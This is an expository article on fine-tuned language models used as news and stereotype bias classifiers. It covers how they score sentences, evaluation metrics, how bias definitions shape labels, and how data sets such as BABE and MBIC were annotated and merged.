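# Fine-tuned language models as bias classifiers: labelling the data, training, testing, and use in debiasing

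## What a bias classifier does and how it is scored

A bias classifier is a language model that labels a piece of text, usually one sentence, as "biased" or "neutral". Researchers build one by taking a model already trained on a very large amount of general text and training it further on a few thousand sentences labelled by hand, a step known as fine-tuning. Most of this work concerns news and Wikipedia, where readers expect neutral writing but often find bias.

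*Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text* (Pryzant, Diehl Martinez and colleagues, 2019) gives the example headline "John McCain exposed as an unprincipled politician" and a neutral version that replaces "exposed" with "described". Both headlines report the same accusation, but "exposed" implies that it is true, while "described" only implies that someone made it. A classifier that receives these headlines one at a time should label the first biased and the second neutral. It can only use the verb to tell them apart, because every other word, including "unprincipled", is the same in both.

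### From sentence to verdict

Most current classifiers use an encoder, a pretrained model that turns text into numbers. The usual choices are BERT, which Google released in 2018, and RoBERTa, a version that Facebook trained for longer and on more text. The process runs as follows:

1. The software splits the sentence into tokens (words or parts of words) and puts a special marker in front of them.
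2. The encoder replaces the marker and each token with a vector, which is a list of numbers. In the standard-size versions of BERT and RoBERTa, each vector has 768 numbers.
3. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, every vector changes according to the other vectors in the sentence, so the same word ends up with different numbers in different surroundings.
4. A small added layer takes the marker's final vector, which by now carries information from the whole sentence, and multiplies it by a set of learned weights. This gives two numbers, one for "biased" and one for "neutral".
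5. A function called softmax converts the two numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. The probability of "biased" is the classifier's score.

Ghosh, Mosharafa and Groh (2025), in *To Bias or Not to Bias*, write the last two steps as y = softmax(hW), where h is the marker's vector and W is the set of weights. If the added layer gives 1.2 for "biased" and −0.3 for "neutral", the score is e^1.2 / (e^1.2 + e^−0.3), or about 0.82.

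The third step is the classifier's main advantage over a list of loaded words. *Neural Based Statement Classification for Biased Language* (Hube and Fetahu, 2018) compares a sentence that defines abortion as murder with the sentence "In 2008 he was convicted of murder." "Murder" is inflammatory in the first and a plain legal term in the second. Unlike a word list, an encoder can treat the two sentences differently.

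The user sets a threshold, commonly 0.5, and the classifier flags every sentence that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more biased sentences but also flags more neutral ones. The score estimates how likely the label "biased" is, not how strong the bias is, so a sentence at 0.95 is not necessarily more slanted than one at 0.70.

### Three kinds of bias

Lexical bias is slant in word choice, such as the use of "exposed". Some authors call it linguistic bias. An editor can usually remove it by changing a word or two, without altering the facts.

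Informational bias is slant in the choice of facts. *In Plain Sight* (Fan, White and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from a Fox News article on Democratic presidential candidates who were demanding the release of the Mueller report, which presented the findings of an investigation into Russian interference in American politics. The article added that several of them "sought to gather new supporters and their email addresses" by putting out petitions. None of those words is loaded, and the remark would be harmless in an article about campaigning, but here it suggests that the candidates were exploiting the affair.

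A social stereotype is a belief about a group of people that a sentence presupposes. For example, Pryzant and colleagues collected this sentence from Wikipedia: "A lead programmer usually spends his career mired in obscurity." The word "his" implies that programmers are men.

Most classifiers described here learn from examples of lexical bias, which is bias by word choice. *News Ninja*, a 2024 paper on collecting bias labels through a game, calls fine-tuning on labelled sentences the most common approach to detecting linguistic bias. Lexical bias suits a classifier that reads one sentence at a time. In *Neural Media Bias Detection Using Distant Supervision With BABE*, Spinde, Plank and colleagues (2021) studied lexical bias and collected only single sentences, because this kind of bias rarely depends on anything outside the sentence. Their data set, BABE, contains 3,700 news sentences labelled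 by trained annotators, and much of the later work relies on it. According to *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025), developers have mostly trained separate classifiers for stereotypes, using separate benchmarks.

Lexical bias may well be the smaller part of the problem. Fan and colleagues marked every biased passage in 300 news articles and found 1,249 cases of informational bias against 478 of lexical bias. They suggest that journalists consciously avoid loaded words but can still slant a story through what they include. When they fine-tuned BERT on these articles, it caught only about 43% of the sentences with informational bias and 39% of those with lexical bias, though it had far fewer lexical examples to learn from. *You Are What You Read* (2026), a study of Hindi political news, computed 130 surface features for each article and also concluded that bias there depends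 mainly on context and inference. A classifier trained on loaded words may therefore pass a slanted sentence made of neutral words because its training data did little to teach it to flag such sentences.

### From word lists to fine-tuned encoders

*Linguistic Models for Analyzing and Detecting Biased Language* (Recasens, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Jurafsky, 2013) used Wikipedia edits that volunteers had made to restore a neutral point of view. Its model was a logistic regression, a simple statistical method that adds up weighted clues. Many of the clues came from lists of hedges such as "apparently", verbs such as "realize" that presuppose a fact, and positive and negative words. The task was narrower than today's, because the model received a sentence already known to be biased and had to pick the word responsible. It was right 34% of the time. The most popular answer among ten crowd workers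 was right 37% of the time, which suggests that these edits are subtle.

Hube and Fetahu moved to classifying whole sentences with recurrent networks, which process a sentence word by word and keep a running summary. Across three Wikipedia data sets, their most consistent network reached an average F1 (a score between 0 and 1, defined below) of 0.77, against 0.64 for a classifier built on the 2013 features. Its F1 fell to about 0.70 on the hardest set, where the neutral sentences had also come from disputed edits.

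Transformers, the family of models that includes BERT and RoBERTa, then became the main approach within a few years. *The Media Bias Taxonomy* (Spinde, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2023), a review of 96 papers on detecting media bias, classed 5 of the 17 papers from 2019 as mainly transformer-based, and 5 of the 8 from the first months of 2022. Transformers also scored much higher on BABE, where Spinde and colleagues report an F1 of 0.569 for a system with hand-made features, 0.789 for BERT and 0.804 for their best model. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the older system, which worked on single words and flagged a whole sentence if it flagged any word in it. But a transformer also did better in *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* (2025), where RoBERTa labelled 77% of political news texts correctly and a recurrent network 57%.

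Large chat models can now do the same job from a written instruction, but researchers still use the smaller encoders. For example, a July 2026 study of explainability in media bias detection used BERT and RoBERTa models fine-tuned on BABE.

### What people use them for

A bias classifier can be used to highlight biased text for readers. Hinterreiter (2026), in *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias*, tested six kinds of visual cue on 214 people. Participants who had seen biased phrases highlighted were later better at marking biased words in new statements without help. The highlights came from expert labels, so the experiment does not show what happens when a classifier highlights the wrong words.

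A second use is to measure how slanted news outlets are, by running a model over thousands of articles and comparing the totals for each outlet. The *Media Bias Detector* (2025) does this for topic, tone and political lean, though with prompted chat models instead of a fine-tuned encoder.

Developers also filter text before training other models on it. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and tested the filtering methods they found. The filters removed harmful text, but they also left vulnerable groups less represented in what remained. These filters target harmful content rather than slant, but a bias classifier used as a filter could have the same effect.

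The last use is to decide which sentences get rewritten. In Ghosh, Mosharafa and Groh's *AutoJourn* (2026), a system that generates news articles, a RoBERTa classifier trained on BABE scores each sentence, and a second model rewrites only the sentences that the classifier flags. An editor can see and undo the rewrite of a neutral sentence that was wrongly flagged, but nothing draws attention to a biased sentence that the classifier missed.

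### The scores

Researchers score a classifier by running it on sentences that people have already labelled and counting how often its labels match the human ones. In an invented but not unusual example, people have labelled 40 of 100 sentences biased and the other 60 neutral.

| Human label | Flagged as biased | Passed as neutral | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Neutral | 12 | 48 | 60 |
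| Total | 42 | 58 | 100 |

Precision is the share of flagged sentences that are biased (30 of 42, or 0.71). Recall is the share of biased sentences that the classifier flags (30 of 40, or 0.75). The false positive rate is the share of neutral sentences that it flags (12 of 60, or 0.20).

Precision or recall alone can mislead. Hube and Fetahu report a precision of 0.917 in their abstract, but the same model's recall on the same data was 0.668, so it missed about a third of the biased statements.

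F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which comes to 0.73 here. It is high only when both are high. It doesn't count the 48 neutral sentences that the classifier correctly passed, so a classifier that flags too much can still score fairly well. One that flagged all 100 sentences would be useless, yet with a precision of 0.40 and a recall of 1 it would have an F1 of 0.57. Many papers therefore report macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "biased" and "neutral", which is 0.77 for the table.

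The Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, uses all four cells:

MCC = (30 × 48 − 12 × 10) / √(42 × 40 × 60 × 58) ≈ 0.55

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 when every answer is right, around 0 when the answers are no better than guesses, and −1 when every answer is wrong. A classifier that flags everything gets 0 by convention. MCC is usually lower than F1. On BABE, *HierBias* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.763 and an MCC of 0.612 for plain RoBERTa, and 0.853 and 0.723 for its own model.

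Scores from different papers are hard to compare, even for one model on one data set. Ghosh and colleagues reported an F1 of 0.926 for their classifier on BABE, while *HierBias* reports 0.831 for the same classifier. Ghosh and colleagues describe fine-tuning on the full data set, so their test sentences may have been among the training sentences, which would inflate their score.

Precision also depends heavily on the base rate, the share of sentences that are biased. The base rate is 40% in the table and about half in BABE, whose makers sought out biased sentences. In the articles that Fan and colleagues annotated, fewer than 6% of sentences contained lexical bias. Suppose the classifier in the table keeps its recall of 0.75 and its false positive rate of 0.20 on 1,000 sentences, of which 56 are biased. It catches 42 of the biased sentences and wrongly flags about 189 neutral ones, so precision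 drops from 0.71 to 0.18.

The most important figure for a gate is the share of passed text that is biased, and none of these scores gives it directly. In the table, 10 of the 58 passed sentences are biased, or 17%. In the second example, 14 of about 769 are biased, or just under 2%, although the classifier misses a quarter of the biased sentences in both cases.

### How far the human labels agree

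All of these scores treat the human labels as correct, but people often disagree about bias. The usual measure of their agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement among annotators with the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two annotators each call half the sentences biased. By chance they would disagree on about 50 in every 100. If they disagree on 30, alpha is 1 − 30/50, or 0.40.

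Spinde and colleagues report that value for BABE, and it is high for this field. Hube and Fetahu found 0.12 for crowd workers judging Wikipedia statements. Agreement also depends on the kind of bias. For *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026), Wessel, Spinde and colleagues asked 354 people to rate whole news articles on a six-point scale. Among people who worked from the same definition, alpha was 0.56 for political bias, 0.17 for linguistic bias and 0.11 for gender bias.

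The table above shows 22 classifier errors. If the annotators who labelled the sentences agreed with each other only as well as BABE's did, another group of annotators would probably have given the classifier's answer on some of those 22.

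## Defining bias and choosing the sentences to label

Before anyone labels a sentence, the makers of a data set define bias and choose which sentences the annotators will see. A classifier trained on the data learns to flag whatever that definition led annotators to mark, and it learns only from the kinds of sentence they were shown.

### One name, several definitions

Wessel and colleagues cite a 2023 review of 115 media bias data sets, most of which relied on varying and often unstated definitions of bias. Their 2026 experiment, mentioned earlier for its agreement figures, tested whether annotators apply the same everyday idea of bias whatever instructions they receive. If they did, the differences in definition would matter little.

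The experiment covered linguistic, gender, political and context bias, the last of which is slant through what an article leaves out or adds. For each of these four categories, the researchers took three concepts from published work and defined each one in a short version with one example and a long version with three, which made 24 definitions. Each of 354 people in the United States received one definition per category at random, read six news articles, and rated from 1 to 6 how far they agreed that each article contained that kind of bias. The 300 articles came from 39 outlets across the political spectrum. Every article received ratings under every definition, so differences between the average ratings reflect the definitions and not the articles.

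The largest differences appeared for linguistic bias:

| What the definition counted as linguistic bias | Example of biased wording | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded word choice | "Police crushed a mob after midnight." | 3.77 |
| Grammar that hides who acted | "Disability benefits were cut by 8%." | 3.40 |
| Demeaning labels for people | "overrun by junkies" | 2.97 |

The middle of the scale is 3.5, so on average people leaned towards calling the articles biased under the first definition and unbiased under the other two. Ratings varied less between definitions in the other categories. For gender bias, they ranged from 2.33, under a definition about who gets quoted as an expert, to 2.02, under one about stereotyped traits. For political and context bias, the gap was about 0.2 points.

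The length of the definition had little effect on ratings. Longer versions raised ratings of linguistic bias from 3.24 to 3.50 and had no detectable effect in the other three categories. Expanding the annotation guidelines with more explanation of the same concept is therefore unlikely to change the labels much. The raters' politics and attitudes to gender had even less effect, shifting ratings by under 0.1 points once the researchers had accounted for the definition.

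These shifts in average ratings are small compared with the other sources of variation. The choice of concept accounted for about 4% of the variation in linguistic bias ratings and about 1% or less in the other categories. People who used the same definition still disagreed a great deal, as shown by their low alphas for linguistic and gender bias. Wessel and colleagues also chose very different concepts, so the definitions behind two real data sets may differ less than these three do. But in three of the four categories, the definition mattered most for borderline articles in the middle of the scale, where a classifier most needs good labels.

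GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B did the same task and followed the definitions more closely than people did. For linguistic bias, the gap between the highest-rated and lowest-rated concept was 1.08 to 1.47 points, depending on the model, compared with about 0.8 for people. For context bias, it was more than 0.7 in every model, compared with 0.2 for people. The one exception was Llama on gender bias, where it gave almost every article the lowest rating. Wessel and colleagues suggest that people bring a general sense of bias to the task, which blurs the differences between definitions, while models take the wording literally. The models' stated confidence barely changed as their ratings shifted, so it could not be used to detect the shifts. GPT-4o and Claude also agreed with each other much more than any of the models agreed with people, so agreement between two models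 is weak evidence that their labels match human judgement.

The researchers released all 37,296 ratings, with the 24 definitions, as the Multi-Definition Bias Detection Dataset (MUDD). They recommend that anyone who builds a data set publish the exact text of the definition, and that anyone who uses a language model as an annotator try at least two distinct definitions and report how much the labels change.

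### Training on one data set and testing on another

A classifier trained on one data set and tested on another can be marked wrong for correctly applying the definition of bias it learned. Suppose the annotators of the first data set marked only loaded words, while those of the second also marked grammar that hides who acted. The classifier will label "Disability benefits were cut by 8%" as unbiased, which is correct under the first definition but an error under the second. Training on more sentences labelled under the first definition would not help, and researchers cannot tell from the score alone whether the classifier misread the sentence or the two groups of annotators had different instructions.

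Something like this may have happened between BABE and BASIL, a set of 300 news articles that Fan and colleagues annotated. In *The Promises and Pitfalls of LLM Annotations in Dataset Labeling*, Horych, Mandl and colleagues (2024) trained a RoBERTa classifier on BABE and tested it on both datasets. On held-out BABE sentences, it had a precision of 0.92 and a recall of 0.77. On BASIL, its precision was 0.17 and its recall 0.38. Biased sentences are much rarer in BASIL, which would lower precision anyway but does not explain why recall halved.

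Both data sets cover bias by word choice, but BASIL's annotators marked bias towards a particular target, such as a politician, and kept informational bias as a separate category, while BABE's annotators judged the sentence as a whole. Horych and colleagues counted BASIL's informational bias as neutral and found that their classifiers often flagged it as biased. Under a broader definition, some of those false positives would have been correct. The two data sets also differ in their articles and annotators, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from the definitions.

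A classifier may fail to learn even a clearly stated definition. *DefVerify* (2024) wrote out the definition behind each of six widely used hate speech data sets, then used short statements to test a model trained on each data set. For most of the data sets, the model failed to recognise some things that the definition named. The same check would suit news bias. A builder whose definition includes hidden agents can write twenty sentences with hidden agents and see whether the classifier flags them.

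### What happened with stereotype benchmarks

Researchers studying stereotypes had already run into the problem of unclear definitions. In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021) examined four benchmarks that test language models for stereotypes. Two, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, consist of sentence pairs written by crowd workers, and researchers count how often a model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence than to its counterpart. The other two, WinoBias and Winogender, test whether a system links "he" and "she" to occupations in stereotyped ways.

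The paper takes its title from a StereoSet item labelled as a test of racial stereotypes. The item opens with "I really like Norweigan salmon" (misspelled in the original), and the model then chooses between an exchange student who starred in art shows and one who starred in the football team. The item concerns a fish and a nationality, not a race, and neither continuation relates to the opening.

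Blodgett and colleagues asked what harm each item should measure and, separately, how well it measures that harm. For many items, the intended harm was unclear. One CrowS-Pairs item, for example, contrasts a Scottish racehorse with an American one. A StereoSet item tests whether a model is more likely to describe a mother as "caring" or "mean". The harmful belief is that mothers are more caring than fathers, which the item cannot detect because it changes the adjective instead of the parent.

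The researchers then checked random samples of about 100 items from each data set. They found no problem in 58% of the Winogender items, 22% and 38% of the items in the two parts of WinoBias, 3% of those in CrowS-Pairs, and 6% and 0% of those in the two parts of StereoSet. Even if someone had corrected every slip in spelling, grammar and consistency, the share of sound items in StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs would have been 10% or lower.

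Others have since repaired some of the items. *BanStereoSet* (2024), a version of StereoSet in Bangla, corrected five of the problems by hand. The most common, which affected 58 sentences, was a comparison between groups or attributes that do not belong together. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, edited the gender items of both StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs and removed those they could not fix. They then scored several encoders on both benchmarks to see whether the two now agreed on which models were more stereotyped. The correlation rose from 0.33 to 0.45. StereoSet had focused on personality traits and CrowS-Pairs on behaviour, and also balancing the kinds of gender stereotype in each helped more than the edits had, raising the correlation to 0.67.

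*Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (December 2025) still lists missing and inconsistent definitions among the basic limits of bias research. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks with the same stated purpose often ranked the models quite differently. One of them, a question-answering test called BBQ, is often the only bias benchmark that companies report when they release a model. The ranking by BBQ accuracy was closer to the rankings from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests.

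*Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) compared ten tools for auditing occupational gender bias on ten frontier models. Eight of the tools detected bias, but their rankings of the models agreed no better than chance. The rankings still did not agree after the researchers added six much weaker models, so the disagreement is more likely due to the tools measuring different things than to the frontier models being too similar to rank. Each tool had only 12 to 40 test items, so the study could have missed a weak agreement.

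These benchmarks test models that produce text, but developers have also used their sentences to train classifiers, so the benchmarks' flaws affect classifiers too. In *Detecting Stereotypes and Anti-stereotypes the Correct Way Using Social Psychological Underpinnings*, Shejole and Bhattacharyya (2025) tried two stereotype classifiers trained on data derived from StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. One labelled "My dog is cute" as a gender stereotype, and the other labelled "Man went to the mosque" as a stereotype.

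Shejole and Bhattacharyya built a new data set, StereoDetect, around an explicit definition of a stereotype. They define it as an overgeneralisation with four parts: a target group, an attribute, the relation between them, and the society that holds the belief. On their test sentences, the two older classifiers reached macro F1 scores of 0.44 and 0.63, while their own model reached 0.95. The comparison favours their model because it was trained on sentences from the same data set. The scores are less useful than their observation that the older data contained no neutral sentences naming a social group, which gave a classifier little chance to learn that a sentence can mention Muslims or women without stereotyping them. StereoDetect includes about 1,800 of these neutral sentences.

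### How BABE's makers found their sentences

Choosing sentences for a news data set is also difficult, because the neutral examples matter as much as the biased ones. For BABE, Spinde and colleagues chose 12 controversial topics and 14 American news outlets from the left, centre and right. They searched an online news archive by keyword for articles published between January 2017 and June 2020, then picked sentences from the results by hand, using guidelines with examples of biased and neutral wording. They wanted more biased sentences than neutral ones, but the annotators judged only 49% of the 3,700 sentences biased. Some of the neutral sentences had therefore probably looked biased to whoever picked them.

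Of these sentences, 1,700 came from an earlier data set, *MBIC*. Spinde, Rudnitckaia and colleagues (2021) collected them in much the same way from about 1,000 articles in eight outlets. They tried to use only news reports, not commentary, because they wanted examples of subtle bias in writing that readers expect to be factual.

Ordinary news contains far less bias of this kind. A 2022 work by Horych, cited by Horych and colleagues, found that about 10% of sentences in a sample of news articles were biased. In BASIL, where annotators went through whole articles, less than 6% of sentences contain lexical bias.

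Researchers enrich a sample, meaning they include more biased sentences than a random draw would, mainly to save money. BABE's annotators earned €15 an hour and labelled about 40 sentences an hour. With five annotators per sentence, each sentence cost nearly €1.90. BABE contains about 1,820 biased sentences. To find that many in a random sample where 10% are biased, the annotators would have had to label about 18,000 sentences. That would have cost roughly €34,000 instead of €7,000, with most of the extra money spent on labelling neutral sentences.

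### What enrichment costs

An enriched data set overstates how common bias is, and precision measured on it will not hold for ordinary news. Anyone who knows the true base rate can correct for this with arithmetic. Problems caused by sentences missing from the data set are harder to correct.

Neutral sentences in an enriched sample are atypical. In MBIC, Spinde and colleagues took most of the biased examples from left-wing and right-wing outlets and used the two centre outlets, Reuters and USA Today, mainly for neutral ones. They warn that the resulting difference between outlets reflects how they collected the data, not how biased the outlets are. A classifier trained on the data may still learn to treat the style of a news agency as a sign of neutrality. The sample also contains few sentences on uncontroversial subjects, which make up much of an ordinary newspaper.

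Selection also tends to miss subtle bias, because the person or program choosing the sentences has to notice it first. This effect is easiest to calculate when a classifier makes the selection. Horych and colleagues ran an existing bias classifier over about 400,000 news sentences and drew a sample in which the classifier had judged exactly half the sentences biased. This saved them from labelling many neutral sentences only to discard them.

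Suppose the builder of a new data set uses an existing classifier, with a recall of 0.75 and a false positive rate of 0.20, to sort 100,000 news sentences, of which 10,000 are biased. The classifier flags 7,500 biased sentences and 18,000 neutral ones, and passes 2,500 biased sentences and 72,000 neutral ones. If the builder then draws 5,000 sentences at random from each group, the flagged sample will contain about 1,470 biased sentences and the passed sample about 170. The share of biased sentences that are of the kind the classifier misses falls from 25% in the original news sentences to about 10% in the new data set.

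A new classifier trained on this sample learns from few of the sentences its predecessor missed. If the test sentences come from the same sample, they also include few of these difficult cases, so the measured recall will be too high. Selecting sentences by hand probably has a similar effect, since a person skimming articles for examples is more likely to notice "crushed a mob" than a slightly slanted verb. Missing biased sentences is the most serious error for a classifier used as a gate, and a test on enriched data will tend to underestimate how often it happens.

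Hate speech research has measured the problem most clearly, by comparing enriched data with random samples. Hateful posts make up under 3% of Twitter posts, by an estimate quoted in *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021). Because they are so rare, people building data sets usually search for them with lists of words, and miss hateful posts that use none of those words. *NaijaHate* (2024) found that 0.16% of posts in a representative sample of Nigerian Twitter were hateful, compared with 31% in English hate speech data sets. Average precision, which summarises precision over all possible thresholds, was only 34% on the representative sample.

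Enrichment can change which system looks best. *HateDay* (2024) tested hate speech classifiers on a random sample of one day's tweets. Academic classifiers had outperformed Perspective API, a widely used commercial tool, on the usual data sets, but Perspective often did better on the random tweets. Political hate was much more common in the random sample than the attention it gets in academic work would suggest. Across languages, performance depended on how well the existing data covered the targets of hate that occur in practice, not on how much data there was.

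*NaijaHate* recommends labelling a small stratified sample, with set shares of different kinds of post, and adding a larger and more varied set through active learning, in which the current model helps choose the next examples to label. Someone building a news bias dataset could also keep the enriched sentences for training and draw a separate test set at random from whole articles. If 10% of sentences are biased, a random sample of 3,000 would contain about 300 biased ones, enough to measure recall to within about five percentage points. Labelling all 3,000 at BABE's rates of pay would cost under €6,000.

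## Collecting human labels and merging disagreement

Several people usually judge each sentence in a data set, and the makers of the data set then merge their answers into one label. Crowd workers labelled 1,700 news sentences for MBIC, and eight trained annotators labelled the same sentences again for BABE. Comparing the two sets of labels can show how much they depend on who gives them.

### The labelling procedure

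For MBIC, Spinde and colleagues recruited 784 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. The instructions gave examples of biased wording and asked annotators to leave their personal preferences aside. Anyone who failed a question about the instructions had to read them again. Each annotator then received 20 sentences on mixed topics, in random order and without the name of the outlet, and did three things with each:

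1. Mark the words or phrases that make the sentence biased.
2. Judge the whole sentence as biased or impartial.
3. Say whether it is opinionated, factual or a mixture of the two.

Ten people judged each sentence. BABE kept the same three steps. Marking words first makes annotators look for evidence before they judge the sentence, but it may also influence their judgment, since someone who has just marked a word is unlikely to call the sentence impartial.

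The wording of the question could matter too. Spinde, Kreuter and colleagues (2021), in *Do You Think It's Biased?*, contrast "How biased is the article?" with "How did the article treat the American president?" They collected 824 questions from 74 earlier studies, reduced them to 48, and had 663 people answer them about 190 articles. Only 21 proved suitable and reliable for measuring perceived bias. Almost none of the earlier work explained how the questions had been chosen.

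Even experienced annotators often mark different words. For Hinterreiter's study of visual cues, three researchers marked biased words in short news statements. All three marked 119 words, and two of the three marked another 97, which the group then discussed. In a statement about the American midterm elections, all three marked "grappling" and "Team Blue made a risky bet". Two also marked "greatest legal triumph" and the word "curdling", used to describe the economy. The third marked "on abortion rights" instead. After discussion, they agreed to count "greatest legal triumph" and "curdling" as biased. Agreement (alpha) was 0.47 among all three researchers and 0.61 between the two with the most experience.

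### Crowd workers and trained annotators

BABE's annotators were meant to recognise biased wording, distinguish it from language that is merely polarising, and judge from a politically neutral position. They were master's students hired from English-taught programmes in data science, computer science, psychology or intercultural communication, all with grades in the top 20%.

During each annotator's first three weeks, the group met weekly to discuss the labels. Annotators handed in their work before each meeting so that they could not influence one another, and then had to explain their decisions. Spinde and colleagues kept only labels that the annotator could explain, and discarded one person's labels for this reason. They also revised the guidelines several times after the meetings. Each annotator went on to label at least 1,700 sentences, compared with 20 for a crowd worker.

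| The same 1,700 sentences | Crowd workers (MBIC) | Trained annotators (BABE) |
|---|---|---|
| People per sentence | 10 | 8 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Majority said biased | 59.9% | 43.9% |
| Majority said neutral | 31.4% | 47.1% |
| Tied vote | 8.8% | 9.1% |
| Words counted as biased | 3,283 | 1,530 |

If the votes split about evenly between "biased" and "neutral", these alphas mean two crowd workers disagreed on roughly 40% of the sentences and two trained annotators on roughly 30%. Training and selection together removed about a quarter of the disagreement.

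MBIC's crowd workers also marked more than twice as many words as BABE's annotators. A word counted as biased if four of ten people marked it in MBIC, or three of eight in BABE, and these thresholds are too similar to explain the gap. The difference in pay might explain it. BABE's annotators earned an hourly wage, while MBIC's workers earned a small bonus for each word that at least one other person also marked and lost a little for each word that nobody else marked. Nine other people read the same sentence, so marking a doubtful word was often worth the risk.

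Untrained readers sometimes mark too few words. In Hinterreiter's experiment, the 214 participants found on average only 32% of the words that the researchers had marked, although 76% of the words they marked were correct.

### Whether higher agreement means better labels

BABE's makers take the higher agreement as evidence of higher quality. But agreement would also rise if the eight annotators had picked up the same habits at the weekly meetings. Discarding the labels of someone whose reasons did not convince the organisers also tends to raise alpha, even if that person was right. Three researchers who labelled political news for *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* also discussed doubtful cases every week. Their Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement similar to alpha, was 0.65 to 0.68.

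Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, showed how much agreement instructions alone can produce. They split 60 people into three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not:

- One group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" Its kappa was 0.20.
- Another group judged whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, with only a short definition to go by. Its kappa was 0.15.
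- The last group answered that same question with detailed guidelines. Its kappa was 0.78.

The annotators with detailed guidelines agreed because they were applying the same written policy. Guidelines with a different line between hateful and merely rude might have produced as much agreement on different labels. High agreement therefore shows that annotators applied a standard consistently, but it doesn't show that the standard was good.

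A better test is to compare the labels with the judgement of people outside the group. *NewsUnfold* (Hinterreiter, Wessel and colleagues, 2024) did this for labels from ordinary readers. Its news site highlighted the verdicts of a classifier trained on BABE, and visitors clicked to agree or disagree with each one. The readers' alpha was 0.50, higher than BABE's. But experts who labelled 310 of the same sentences disagreed with the readers' majority on 28, and on 25 of those the experts saw bias where the readers had not.

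Many of these 28 sentences were mostly direct quotes, which readers may not have known how to judge. Excluding those sentences left 11 disagreements, and in ten of them the readers had missed the bias. Seeing the classifier's label first may have swayed the readers, though in an earlier trial with 206 people it raised alpha only from 0.20 to 0.23. Labels with high agreement still included errors, nearly all of them biased text labelled neutral.

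BABE may have a similar problem, since Hinterreiter and colleagues, who include its lead author, write that it often labels subtly biased sentences as not biased. Comparing its labels with MBIC's shows where to look for these sentences. A majority of MBIC's crowd workers called about 1,018 of the shared sentences biased, while a majority of BABE's trained annotators called about 746 biased. So most crowd workers, but not most trained annotators, called at least about 272 sentences biased.

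The crowd may have mistaken strong language for bias in some of these sentences, an error the students' training was meant to prevent, while in others the students may have learned to ignore slight bias. We can't tell these cases apart from the agreement figures, but a new group of experts could settle much of the question by labelling the sentences without seeing the earlier votes. Until then, a classifier trained on BABE will learn to label sentences of this kind as unbiased.

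### Merging the votes

Both data sets use majority voting, which gives a sentence the label that more than half of its annotators chose. This is simple, but it treats close and unanimous votes alike. The table covers panels of five annotators, and its last column gives the chance that a new panel would reverse the label if the first panel's split matched the split among all possible annotators.

| Votes (biased–neutral) | Merged label | Share voting "biased" | Chance of reversal |
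|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | Biased | 1.0 | 0% |
| 4–1 | Biased | 0.8 | 6% |
| 3–2 | Biased | 0.6 | 32% |
| 2–3 | Neutral | 0.4 | 32% |
| 1–4 | Neutral | 0.2 | 6% |
| 0–5 | Neutral | 0.0 | 0% |

Majority voting gives a sentence with a 5–0 annotator vote the same training label as one with a 3–2 vote, although about one new panel in three would reverse the 3–2 result.

BABE's alpha of 0.40 means that about three in ten pairs of annotators disagree on the average sentence. Five annotators form ten pairs, of which six disagree in a 3–2 vote and four in a 4–1 vote. If every divided vote were 3–2, half the sentences would be divided, and if every one were 4–1, three quarters would be, so at least half of BABE's sentences probably had a dissenting vote.

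The number of annotators also affects the labels. BABE's eight annotators split 4–4 on about 154 of the 1,700 sentences, and these ties were labelled "no agreement". When Spinde and colleagues extended the data set to 3,700 sentences, they used five of the eight annotators throughout. Five people cannot tie on a yes-or-no question, so the "no agreement" class disappeared.

The annotators still disagreed, however. Removing three annotators at random from a 4–4 vote leaves a 3–2 split in 86% of cases and a 4–1 split in the other 14%. Each tied sentence now has a definite label, but that label depends on which annotators left. Alpha barely changed, from 0.39 to 0.40, though the larger set also includes 2,000 new sentences.

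Another rule is to give more weight to confident annotators, but Wessel and colleagues found that confident annotators gave more extreme ratings without agreeing more closely with one another. *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026) merged its labels with a much more inclusive rule, assigning an emotion to a text if any annotator had chosen it. A builder who wants a classifier to miss few biased sentences could label a sentence biased when two of five annotators say so, and accept more false alarms.

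### Who the annotators are

The result of a vote also depends on who the annotators are. *Voices in a Crowd* (2024) reports that 44.3% of MBIC's annotators leaned left, 26.7% leaned right and 29.1% placed themselves in the centre. Annotators with similar politics agreed with one another more, especially liberals.

In Hinterreiter's experiment, both liberals and conservatives were worse at telling biased words from neutral ones when a statement matched their own politics. Measured by F1, the effect was clear only for liberals, but the sample contained fewer conservatives. Wessel and colleagues found that politics shifted people's average ratings by less than 0.1 points. The two findings are compatible because those averages cover articles from both left and right, so someone who is lenient towards one side and strict towards the other can still have an ordinary average.

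If the effect holds for annotators, a mostly left-leaning panel will miss more bias in left-leaning text, and majority voting will discard the labels of the few conservatives who notice it. BABE's creators trained their annotators to judge neutrally but acknowledge that they cannot guarantee neutrality.

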